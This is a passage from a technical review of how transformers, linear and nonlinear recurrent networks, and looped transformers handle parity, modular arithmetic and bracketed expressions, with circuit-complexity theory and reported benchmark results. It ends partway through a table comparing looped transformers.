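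To test length generalisation, they trained a three-layer transformer on expressions with 1 to 15 operators and tested it on expressions with 16, 17 and 18. It still did well, which they interpret as a sign that it had learned the solution "to some extent". This is a very small extrapolation, since 18 operators is only 20% more than 15. Delétang and colleagues tested their networks on inputs up to 12.5 times as long as any in training.

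Most of the derivation also resembles the training data. An expression with 18 operators is down to 15, the training maximum, after three reductions, so only the first three of its 18 steps start from an expression larger than any seen in training. The only other new element is the later positions, since the longest derivations grow from about 420 symbols to about 610. Feng and colleagues used a positional encoding based on distance for this experiment, which should make unfamiliar positions less of a problem.

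Such a short extension also cannot reveal a small error rate. A network that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 86% of expressions with 15 operators and 83% with 18, but only 22% with 150. The test also measures length by the number of operators and does not control nesting depth, so it cannot show whether the network handles deeper brackets than it saw in training.

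### What the theorems leave open

The negative theorem describes what happens as expressions grow without limit. It does not give the length at which a particular network must fail, and a large enough transformer can evaluate all expressions of any fixed length in one pass. The theorem therefore does not explain why networks without written steps did badly in the first experiment, where expressions had at most 23 symbols. Those networks may have been too small, or training may not have found a solution that they could express, as happened with parity on eight-bit strings. The theorem also assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different, which has not been proved.

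The positive theorem does not guarantee that training will find the network it describes. That network may also need larger weights as n grows, so it is not a single network that works at every length. The trained networks evidently use a different solution, because they have three layers with 1,024 hidden units in each, while the lookup table in the proof needs on the order of 11⁶ (about 1.8 million) units.

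*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that a network that writes intermediate steps still stays within TC0 if the number of symbols it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With an alphabet of A symbols and room for c×log₂(n) of them, there are n^(c×log₂(A)) possible texts. This number is polynomial in n, so a circuit of polynomial size can check all the texts in parallel. Writing one reduction per line takes far more symbols, because every operator adds at least one line.

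Gai and colleagues also varied the number of written steps. They used the same kind of expression modulo 11, with 20 operators, and trained a three-layer transformer to write only the first L of the 20 steps. When the network worked alone, its accuracy was low for small L and jumped between L = 18 and L = 19. They interpret this as a gain in expressive power. But a network trained on only the first 18 steps was never shown how a derivation ends, which could also explain the jump.

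The same networks scored highly at every L when an outside program managed the derivation. For each step, the program sampled 16 candidates from the network and used an oracle, a perfect checker, to keep a valid one. If all 16 were wrong, it went back to an earlier step. This makes the task much easier, because a network that is right in one sample out of four produces at least one valid candidate 99% of the time if the samples are independent. The network can therefore contribute to a correct derivation even if it can't reliably produce one by itself.

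### GPT-4 and Llama 2

Language models such as GPT-4 were not trained specifically on this task, so their scores depend on the prompt. *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2024) compared seven prompts on ListOps (without the median) and on nested sums, differences and products modulo 100. The formulas had two to four levels of nesting and up to two, three or four operands per operation. Each figure below is an average over all nine combinations of nesting depth and operand limit.

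| Model and prompt | ListOps | Arithmetic modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-4, told that it is a brilliant mathematician | 42% | 6% |
| GPT-4, three examples without steps | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-4, examples with steps in symbols | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-4, examples with steps in words | 58% | 29% |
| GPT-4, asked to think step by step | 71% | 49% |
| GPT-4, the same, most frequent of five answers | 79% | 58% |
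| GPT-3.5, most frequent of five answers | 56% | 35% |
| Neural Data Router | 54% | 38% |

Written steps made the largest difference in arithmetic, but mostly on the simpler formulas. No prompt enabled GPT-4 to solve deeply nested formulas with three or more operands per operation. The averages do not show whether nesting or the individual calculations caused the errors, because the operands had up to two digits, and multiplying 97 by 83 is much harder for a language model than looking up a product of single digits.

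*Assessing the Emergent Symbolic Reasoning Abilities of Llama Large Language Models* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2024) tests Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and two versions with extra training in mathematics, on formulas with one or more levels. Larger models did better, mostly on formulas with one or two levels. Size made almost no difference on the most deeply nested arithmetic. At a single level, where nesting cannot cause errors, most of the arithmetic errors came from reducing negative numbers modulo 100.

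The definition of "modulo" may have contributed to the errors. In the prompt, reducing a number meant keeping its last two digits and its sign, so −137 becomes −37 rather than the usual 63. Under this rule, the result can depend on when the reduction is done. For ((60+70)−50), reducing after every step gives 30−50 = −20, but reducing only at the end gives 80. These answers are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic modulo 100, but a model that evaluated the expression exactly and reduced once could have been marked wrong.

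### Reasoning models and nested tasks since 2025

Models trained to reason at length before answering do much better on ListOps. In 2025, Petruzzellis and colleagues found that their rewriting system clearly outperformed GPT-4o on nested formulas, but the gap was less consistent with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which it either matched or outperformed. Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, tested ten models on 1,000 ListOps expressions with up to eight operations, at least four arguments per operation, and numbers from 1 to 30. They also hid the same computations in stories of about 10,000 tokens, which refer to intermediate results by names such as "Daily Cell Intake" and never give their values.

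| Model | ListOps expression | The same computation in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.3% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.7% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.2% |

Pan and Williams prohibited written reasoning and outside tools, but reasoning models such as o4-mini work through a problem before they give the visible answer. These models' perfect scores therefore do not show that they evaluated the expressions in one pass. The stories add another difficulty because a model has to find the operations before applying them. Language models wrote and checked the stories, so some errors may come from faulty stories.

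*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of depth more directly, though it uses nested calls of simple Python functions rather than bracketed modular arithmetic. The 11 open-weight models tested could write at most eight tokens, which left almost no room for steps. They were right 88 to 100% of the time with one function. The best model reached 52% with four nested functions and 15% with eight.

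Evaluating one level per call often helped, as the theory suggests, but only if the model was reliable on each level. Three OLMo-2 models scored 4 to 6% on expressions with eight levels this way, compared with 0 to 3% in a single call. On expressions with two levels, they scored lower with one level per call than in a single call.

The same pattern appears in ordinary mathematics problems. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered directly got 45.5% right on problems with one equation and 15.4% on those with seven or more. When it wrote out its steps, its accuracy stayed between 82% and 88%. The number of equations is only a rough measure of depth, since two equations need not depend on each other.

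Newer models can do much more without writing out steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to answer directly and still came close to a perfect score on both arithmetic tasks. It scored 98.5% on products of four-digit numbers, and 100% when the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and its answer. These filler tokens contain no intermediate results, but they give the network more positions to compute in, though not more layers in sequence. The scores are consistent with the theorem, since four-digit multiplication has a fixed size.

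Allowing a model to reason does not remove the effect of depth either. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) covers yes-or-no questions that require chains of deductions. With reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to depth 16, but its accuracy declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 performed similarly until depth 12, but at depth 22 its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. All the inputs were well within the models' length limits.

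### Correct steps as evidence of an algorithm

When a transformer writes a correct derivation without outside help, it has repeatedly found the next operation, carried it out and copied the rest. The repetition comes from the generation procedure, so the network alone need not contain a method for evaluating the whole expression in one pass. But the network and its written text together evaluate the expression from the innermost brackets outward, at least on the expressions tested. It is reasonable to say that the model has the algorithm in this sense, just as we say that a person can do long division even if they need paper.

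Correct steps on expressions of one size are weak evidence that a model will get larger ones right. The diffusion model of Kim and No got nearly all ListOps derivations right at the deepest level in training, but only a third one level deeper. Two other training methods reached 19.3% and 18.3% at that greater depth. Derivations that seem to follow a general rule can still depend on the depths or positions that occurred in training.

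A language model's written steps may also not have produced its answer. GPT-5.5 can do the arithmetic in those tests almost perfectly without writing anything, so it could write a correct derivation for an answer it had already computed. An experimenter could check by changing one number in a written line. If the later lines and the answer follow from the altered number, the model is using what it wrote.

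A model that can run code only has to turn the problem into a correct program, which can mean little more than copying the expression if it is already in symbols. The Python interpreter then matches the brackets, stores the partial results and takes the remainders. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), accuracy on arithmetic problems was 38.4% with written steps, 95.0% when the models wrote Python programs and 94.6% when they used Lean, a language for programs and computer-checked proofs. The difference between Lean and written steps grew with the number of operations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger effect for frontier models on circuits of increasing depth, with 88% accuracy when they could run code and 1% without tools.

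## Recurrent networks that carry a running remainder

A recurrent network can keep intermediate results in its state, whereas a transformer that writes out its steps keeps them in the text. Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks that did flat arithmetic modulo 5 perfectly on sequences far longer than those in their training data. But such networks are slow to train because their nonlinear steps have to run one after another.

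A linear recurrent network changes its state by the rule

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

where the matrix A and the vector b depend on the current token but not on the state. Two such updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form, so a computer can merge neighbouring updates in a tree, much as Pert and colleagues merged functions of the form ax+b. The work also grows only in proportion to the length of the text, whereas attention compares every pair of tokens. Researchers have therefore proposed linear networks such as Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 as alternatives to transformers in language models.

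Parity and modular arithmetic became a standard check on these proposals because ordinary recurrent networks can do them and transformers usually can't. Beck and others (2024) compared two new designs on these tasks, the linear mLSTM and the nonlinear sLSTM. The sLSTM solved parity and modular arithmetic without brackets, while the mLSTM scored barely above guessing. Evidently, a network can read its input token by token and still be unable to keep a running remainder, the ability that makes recurrence attractive for these tasks.

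### Parity takes a negative multiplier

For parity, the state can be a single number. It starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by −1 when the input bit is 1 and by 1 when the bit is 0. For a string of any length, the result is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd.

Most linear networks cannot do this because their designers confined the multipliers to values between 0 and 1, which keeps the state from growing out of control. Suppose such a network reads a string of ones. Every step then applies the same update, h → ah + b, and after k steps from 0 the state is

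b(1 − a^k)/(1 − a) if a is less than 1, and kb if a = 1.

In the first case the state approaches a fixed value. With a = 1/2 and b = 1 it goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and in standard 32-bit floating point it rounds to exactly 2 from the 25th step onwards. The network then can't distinguish 25 ones from 26, although the answers differ. In the second case the state grows until it is so large that the next addition is lost to rounding, and the network again can't distinguish one count from the next.

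Sarrof and others (2024) proved this for diagonal matrices, which give each component of the state its own multiplier. Grazzi and colleagues extended the proof to all matrices and to any fixed number of layers. In the general case, the eigenvalues of A replace these multipliers. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it does not turn. A network can compute parity at all lengths in finite precision only if at least one layer has a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue.

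### A larger modulus takes a rotation

Negative multipliers alone do not let a network count modulo 3. On a string of ones, a state with a real multiplier between −1 and 1 eventually either settles on one value or alternates between two, and two values can't represent three remainders. Extra layers of this kind help only with powers of 2. Two layers can count modulo 4 if the second changes sign whenever the first returns to "even", but Grazzi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of such layers can count modulo 3 or 5.

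A recurrent network can track a running sum modulo 5 by storing it as a point on a circle and rotating that point by 72° × d for each digit d. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of rotation to add two numbers. A 72° rotation changes the direction of every nonzero vector in the plane, so its eigenvalues are complex.

DeltaNet can build rotations out of reflections. It multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where the network computes the number β and the unit vector k from the current token. This multiplies the part of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 1, the update erases whatever the network had stored under the "key" k, and DeltaNet then adds a term that writes a new value there. Originally β lay between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range, so that 1 − β can go down to −1. At β = 2, the multiplication reverses the part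 of the state along k, which makes it a reflection.

In the plane, reflecting in a line at angle α takes a point at angle φ to 2α − φ. Reflecting the result in a second line, at angle γ, gives

2γ − (2α − φ) = φ + 2(γ − α).

The two reflections together turn the point by twice the angle between the lines, so lines 36° apart give the 72° turn.

DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token, and a rotation takes two, but it can still add in two ways. In an expression such as 3+2+4, each addition spans two tokens, an operator and a digit, so one layer can complete a rotation in two steps. Alternatively, a first layer can record whether the number of tokens so far is odd or even, which is itself a parity task. A second layer can then store the sum as a mirror image after an odd number of tokens and unreflected after an even number.

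Multiplication generally can't be represented as a rotation of the circle. Multiplying by 2 modulo 5 takes 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 3 and 3 to 1 but leaves 0 in place, whereas a rotation that moves one point moves them all. Multiplying by 0 sends all five remainders to 0, and a rotation never merges two points. Grazzi and colleagues prove that linear networks can imitate any finite-state machine if they apply enough of these updates per token and have enough layers. However, the number of layers in their construction can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the proof is little evidence of what a network of ordinary size will learn.

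### Before and after the change

Grazzi and colleagues trained each network on sequences of length 3 to 40 and tested it on sequences of length 40 to 256. The scores below are for the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means no errors.

| Network | Range of eigenvalues | Parity | Flat arithmetic modulo 5 | Bracketed arithmetic modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
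| mLSTM (linear) | 0 to 1 | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | – | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

The results on parity and flat arithmetic match the theory closely. Both modified networks solve parity. DeltaNet also nearly solves flat arithmetic. Mamba improves only slightly on it, because its matrices are diagonal and so it has no rotations. The change requires no extra computation.

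By contrast, DeltaNet's 0.260 on bracketed arithmetic corresponds to about 41% of answers right. Always giving the same answer would score 0.14 on this scale if it were right about 31% of the time, as it apparently was in the original benchmark. Neither version of Mamba reaches 0.14. The sLSTM scores are also uncertain, because Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce the 1.00 on flat arithmetic and 0.57 on bracketed arithmetic that Beck and others had reported.

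### Richer updates

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) let the network apply several reflections per token, so one token can produce a rotation. They trained it to track rearrangements of objects on sequences of up to 128 elements and tested it on up to 512. Rearranging three objects took two reflections per token and rearranging five took four, as the theory predicts. For four objects, the theory suggested three, but two were enough. The 24 rearrangements of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and any rotation in space is a product of two reflections. The trained network seems to use this shortcut. In one of its heads, both β values were close to 2, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the keys.

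They also prove that a two-layer DeltaNet with one reflection per token can handle three objects, but trained two-layer networks did poorly on them. Transformers can similarly fail to learn parity on short strings, even though they can express it.

Extra reflections helped little on arithmetic. With one to four reflections, the flat scores were 0.915, 0.887, 0.736 and 0.893, and the bracketed scores rose from 0.281 to 0.342. The flat task appears to be the hard version, in which multiplication comes first, because the example in *DeltaProduct* evaluates 2+1−2×2−3 to 1, whereas working from left to right would give 4. DeltaNet's high score therefore can't come from reading only the end of the expression.

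Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, went further and gave every token its own unrestricted matrix. They removed the added term b, leaving h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1}. They call the network bilinear because the new state is linear in the old state and in the input. They also tried versions that divide the state into blocks and mix components only within a block. They trained all the networks on lengths from 2 to 10 and tested them at length 500. The scores use the same scale as before.

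| Network | Parity | Addition modulo 5 | Flat arithmetic modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, full matrix | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocks of 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocks of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Blocks of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Blocks of 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mamba, four layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

Blocks of size 1 can flip a sign, blocks of size 2 can rotate, and only much larger blocks can also handle multiplication. The arithmetic here runs from left to right, so multiplying by 0 erases everything before it, and a network can sometimes find the answer from the last few operations alone. Mamba's score of 0.48 is what a network would get by reading only the last eight operations, assuming that all digits and operators are equally likely. This shortcut does not explain the perfect scores, because the same networks score at least 0.98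 on addition modulo 5, where reading only the end does not help.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic also froze a diagonal network at its random starting weights and trained only the layer that reads the answer off the state. Two training examples, one with even parity and one with odd, were enough for perfect accuracy at length 400. Some of the random multipliers are negative, so some components of the state already change sign at each 1 in the input, and the trained layer only has to find those components. Parity therefore isn't a difficult function in itself. The drawback of the full bilinear network is that its number of weights grows roughly with the cube of its width.

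In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) kept the blocks but scaled the weights so that the absolute values in each row of the matrix add up to at most 1. This prevents the state from growing. The scores below are plain accuracies.

| Network | Parity | Walk around a circle of five | Flat arithmetic | Bracketed arithmetic |
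|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 1 | 51.2% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Blocks of 2 | 100% | 42.5% | 49.3% | 41.7% |
| Blocks of 5 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 42.2% |
| Blocks of 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44.8% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 66.3% |

The walk takes blocks of 5 here, although a rotation fits in a block of 2. The scaling rule forbids a 72° rotation because the absolute values in each row add up to 1.26. The rule allows a matrix that shifts five components by one place, since each row has a single 1, but that matrix needs a block of 5.

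### What brackets still demand

Every change in this series improved how a network updates its state. Together they took flat arithmetic from near failure to 100%, but they gained only a few points on brackets. One reason is limited memory, since a state of fixed size and finite precision can take only finitely many values, while the number of possible stacks multiplies by about 16 with each level of nesting.

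Linear recurrent layers have a second difficulty with brackets. In flat arithmetic, one of the two numbers in each operation is a digit the network has just read. When a bracket closes, both may be results it computed earlier, as in (2+4)×(3−1). A linear layer's matrix depends on the token but not on the state, so the layer cannot multiply one part of its state by another. It can keep a separate component for every combination of stored values, but this is the same table of states that grows with depth. Otherwise, the next layer has to do the multiplication, and the number of layers then limits the nesting depth the network can handle.

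A nonlinear network does not face this second difficulty, which may be why the LSTM scored 66.3% when the best block network scored 44.8%. The LSTM still made many mistakes. In Delétang and colleagues' benchmark, a simple recurrent network with a stack did far better on brackets than the LSTM, so the LSTM there mainly lacked a memory that returns the last item stored. None of the newer experiments varied depth and length separately, so they do not show how deep an expression each network could handle.

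### Beyond TC0, and the price in parallelism

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses circuit theory to rank types of network more generally, by the problems each can solve when the precision of its numbers grows with the input. It also estimates how much longer recurrent networks would take than a transformer to process texts of 64,000 to a million tokens on a perfectly parallel machine.

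| Network | Class | A hardest problem in the class | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mamba | within TC0 | – | none |
| Permutation-diagonal (reroutes and rescales components) | NC1 | products of rearrangements of five objects | none |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | products of many matrices of numbers | about 3 times |
| Nonlinear, numbers with order log n bits | L | whether two points in a graph are connected | about 16 to 20 times |

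PNC1 contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve by adding, subtracting and multiplying numbers and then checking whether the result is positive. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Nobody has proved that any of them is strictly larger, so the ranking depends on the same kind of assumption as the limits on transformers.

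The results from trained networks agreed with the ranking. Only nonlinear networks did well on a graph connectivity task. Nonlinear and DeltaNet-type networks learned to multiply long series of matrices, while transformers and Mamba did not.

Complexity classes don't explain the failures on parity, which is in TC0. Limited precision and the restricted range of multipliers cause those failures. The classes don't explain the failures on brackets either. Evaluating Boolean formulas is in NC1, so Merrill and colleagues have not shown that DeltaNet can't do bracketed arithmetic. But a network that solves one of the hardest problems in a class can't necessarily solve every other problem in that class directly from the symbols.

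### How many examples it takes

A transformer's failure on longer inputs might not matter if its training data covered every length it will be given. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much training data that would take. In more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set from which a network could learn addition modulo m when the test inputs were drawn from the same lengths as the training data. The modulus ranged from 2 to 100 and the maximum length from 5 to 30.

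The study compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks, an LSTM and the bilinear network. Each network was trained in three ways: to give only the final answer, to write all the partial sums after reading the input, or to give each partial sum as it read the corresponding number. For 2 1 0 3 4 modulo 5, the partial sums are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The figures below are for parity, with every length up to the maximum equally likely.

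| Network and supervision | Up to length 5 | Up to length 10 | Up to length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | not learned |
| Transformer, sums written afterwards | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| Transformer, sum at each number | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM, sum at each number | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Bilinear, final answer only | 6 | 27 | 38 |
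| Bilinear, sum at each number | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Two sequences can be enough because parity involves only four combinations of state and symbol, and a sequence of 20 contains each several times. These are best-case results, since a training set counted as sufficient if one of 15 runs succeeded. Longer sequences help the recurrent networks because each example contains more worked steps, but the transformer needs more examples as the length grows.

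The gap widens with the modulus. With a sum at each number, the transformer needed about 190,900 examples to learn addition modulo 20 for lengths up to 10, while the LSTM needed 934. The transformer needed about 3,800 when the sums were written afterwards. With only final answers, it learned addition modulo 5 for lengths up to 5 from 2,600 examples, but failed to learn it for lengths up to 10.

The LSTM did badly when it had to write the sums after reading the whole input. On parity, it needed 692 examples for inputs up to length 10 and 37,100 for inputs up to length 30. It had to recall every digit from a state of fixed size, the weakness that Feng and colleagues identified in their proof about recurrent networks and written derivations.

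The most revealing condition presented the training data in order of length, using every sequence of one length before moving on to the next. The transformer needed about 2.4 million examples to learn lengths up to 10, even when it wrote out its sums. There are 2,441,400 sequences of two to nine digits modulo 5, so it evidently learned the longest inputs only once some of them appeared in training. The bilinear network, trained on final answers only, learned sums of up to 30 digits from 163 examples, none longer than four digits.

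Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared one network that learns all lengths from 2 to 10 with nine networks that learn one length each. Their sharing factor is the total number of examples the nine networks need divided by the number the single network needs. A factor well above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. Both recurrent networks had high factors, except when they wrote the sums afterwards. The transformer's factor was always about 1 or lower. It was 0.28 when the transformer wrote the sums afterwards, meaning the nine separate transformers together needed 72% less data than the single one.

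Part of this interference may come from differences in position. When every input has 10 digits, the next digit to add is always the same distance back, but in mixed-length data that distance varies. The transformer needed 30 written examples to learn addition modulo 5 when every input had length 10, and 1,100 when lengths varied up to 10. High sharing factors and success on longer inputs occurred in the same cases, which suggests that both depend on learning a single step and repeating it.

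### Do these abilities help with language and code?

Grazzi and colleagues trained language models with and without the wider range. A DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights averaged 52.4% on standard benchmarks with it and 53.1% without. The wider range improved DeltaNet's predictions of code and mathematical text, where the researchers expected state tracking to help, but made Mamba's worse. The change is evidently safe for DeltaNet, but the gains are small.

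Siems and colleagues found that language models with more reflections per token scored better on average, and that three reflections largely prevented predictions from getting worse on texts eight times as long as those in training. They suspect that the extra reflections help these networks forget faster. A DeltaNet head with 128 dimensions needs 128 tokens to clear its state, and three reflections per token cut that to about 43. If so, the benefit has little to do with running remainders. A layer with four reflections per token also took more than three times as long to run as a layer with one.

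Dubinin and colleagues found little relation between skill on these tasks and skill at language. They trained models with about 210 million weights on web text and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. DeltaNet scored 16.6, DeltaNet with four reflections 17.2, Mamba2 18.7 and the best block network 19.8. The LSTM, which had the best bracket score in their arithmetic tests, came last with 31.6. Dubinin and colleagues argue that predicting web text mostly rewards retrieving things mentioned earlier, and that few tokens depend on a hidden state that the model must keep updating.

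Program code should contain more such tokens. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the rearrangement task into Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and an occasional print statement shows part of the result. The models learned by predicting the next token, as language models do. DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task from 15,000 sessions and still worked on longer ones with all five seeds. The original DeltaNet and a transformer of the same size did not. A pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, could learn simple swaps when a print statement followed every command, but its accuracy fell as print statements became rarer.

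The trained DeltaNet used the new range of β as the theory predicts. One head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2. Restricting that head to the old range ruined the model's accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference.

Real programs are harder because a reader can't always see what each command does. After "if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a", the two variables are equally likely to be in either order, so the model has to give each order a probability of 1/2. If a print statement then shows that no swap took place, the model must set one probability to 0 and divide the other by the remaining total to bring it back to 1. A linear update can set a component to 0, but it cannot divide by a number that depends on the state. Without the division, the network's state halves with every such round, and after 150 rounds it is exactly zero in 32-bit floating point.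 A nonlinear network can avoid this by rescaling its state at every step.

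## Small transformers that evaluate the innermost brackets first

A recurrent network has to fit every unfinished calculation into a state of fixed size, so it fails when brackets are nested deeply enough. A looped transformer keeps one vector for each symbol, so its memory grows with the expression, and it can rewrite part of the expression each time it applies its layer. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built such a network in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*. Each pass evaluates all the most deeply nested brackets at once and replaces them with their results. After training on expressions of depth 1 and 2, the network made no mistakes at depths 3 to 30.

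### One pass through the layer

The arithmetic version handles addition and multiplication modulo 10, with brackets around every operation. Each symbol enters as a vector of 14 numbers, one for each of the ten digits, two operators and two brackets, with a single 1 marking the symbol. The first pass on ((7+5)×(3+4)) runs as follows.

1. The layer counts brackets from the left, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It also counts from the right with the signs reversed. It marks every position where the larger of the two counts equals the highest count in the whole expression.
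2. Each unbroken run of marked positions becomes a group, here (7+5) and (3+4).
3. Within each group, attention adds up the vectors of the digits and the operator and puts the sum at the operator's position. For the first group, the sum records one 7, one 5 and one +, but not their order.
4. A small network looks up the result, which is 2 for the first group and 7 for the second.
5. The result replaces the operator, the rest of the group becomes blank, and the layer copies all unmarked positions unchanged.

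| Symbol | ( | ( | 7 | + | 5 | ) | × | ( | 3 | + | 4 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Count from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Marked | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

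The left count alone would miss each group's closing bracket, and the right count alone would miss its opening bracket.

The expression is now ( · · 2 · · × · · 7 · · ), where dots mark blanks. In the second pass the highest count is 1, and every position has that count, so 2, × and 7 form a single group. Their product is 14, which the modulus reduces to 4. No brackets remain, and the network stops.

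Ito and colleagues prove that, with the right weights, the method works for Boolean formulas of any depth. Each pass lowers the formula's depth by one without changing its value, so a formula of depth d takes d passes. A pass evaluates only the deepest brackets. In (((1+2)×3)+(4+5)), the first pass evaluates 1+2 but not 4+5, even though 4+5 contains no other brackets.

Because step 3 discards order, the network cannot tell 4−2 from 2−4, so the tasks leave out subtraction. This means the design could not handle the bracketed benchmark of Delétang and colleagues, which includes subtraction and relies on the usual order of operations where brackets are missing. In ListOps, two lists can stand side by side with nothing between them, and their marked positions would merge into one group. Ito and colleagues therefore put a blank after every closing bracket.

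### What training had to find

For the learning experiments, Ito and colleagues started from random weights. They rounded the weights for counting and attention to whole numbers, and the vectors between passes to exact symbols. Rounding normally blocks training, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. So they used a straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but adjusts the weights as if they had not been rounded.

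| Task | Weights | Seeds that converged | Accuracy at depths 3 to 30 | Average symbols at depth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 924 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 8,509 |
| Boolean formulas | 280 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 2,748 |
| ListOps, two or three arguments per list | 4,416 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 18,376 |

The test used 100 expressions at each depth. The accuracies cover only runs that converged. An arithmetic expression with 8,509 symbols contains 2,127 operations, so even one error per thousand operations would have caused about two errors in each of the deepest expressions.

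Judging by the layer sizes, 826 of the 924 arithmetic weights belong to the lookup network, 84 to attention and 14 to bracket counting. Those 14 weights, one per symbol, can each be −1, 0 or 1, giving about 4.8 million combinations. Training found the intended one, with 1 for the opening bracket, −1 for the closing bracket and 0 for every other symbol. The trained attention weights often differed from the hand-made ones but worked just as well.

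No example labelled the brackets or gave an intermediate result. But the training targets put the answer at the outermost operator and left every other position blank, and the number of passes always matched the true depth.

The lookup network had an easier task. There are 200 arithmetic expressions of depth 1, or only 110 combinations if order is ignored, and the training data contained all of them, along with all 88,000 expressions of depth 2. No pairs were held out, so the network could memorise its table.

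The argument behind the proof also applies to the trained network if its counting weights, attention and 110 table entries are correct. Rounding turns every result into an exact symbol, so each later pass receives the same kind of input as the first. A network that performs single operations correctly should therefore also succeed at depth 30, unless numerical problems arise. One could check the trained network for all depths by inspecting its counting weights and attention and testing the 110 sums and products.

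### Ordinary looped transformers on the same data

Full bracketing might make these tasks easy for any looped network. To test this, Ito and colleagues trained more conventional looped transformers, based on *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024).

Fan and colleagues add the original input back in before each pass through the repeated block. During training they supply the number of passes, which for parity equals the number of bits, and compare only the final output with the answer. The block therefore learns to finish short inputs in a few passes and long inputs in many, which favours a step that works at any point in the sequence. After training on parity with up to 20 bits, the network was nearly perfect on inputs of more than 40 bits. On addition and copying, it was almost perfect on inputs ten symbols longer than any in training.

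The looped transformers in the comparison used ordinary attention and trained on the same expressions for the same number of rounds. At test time, they also received each expression's true depth, because they had no built-in rule for when to stop. Ito and colleagues tried three positional encodings with five seeds each. The accuracies below cover only seeds that reached at least 95% on both training depths.

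| Task and positional encoding | Seeds that fitted | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, learned vectors | 1 of 5 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Arithmetic, rotation | 1 of 5 | 73% | 18% | 0% |
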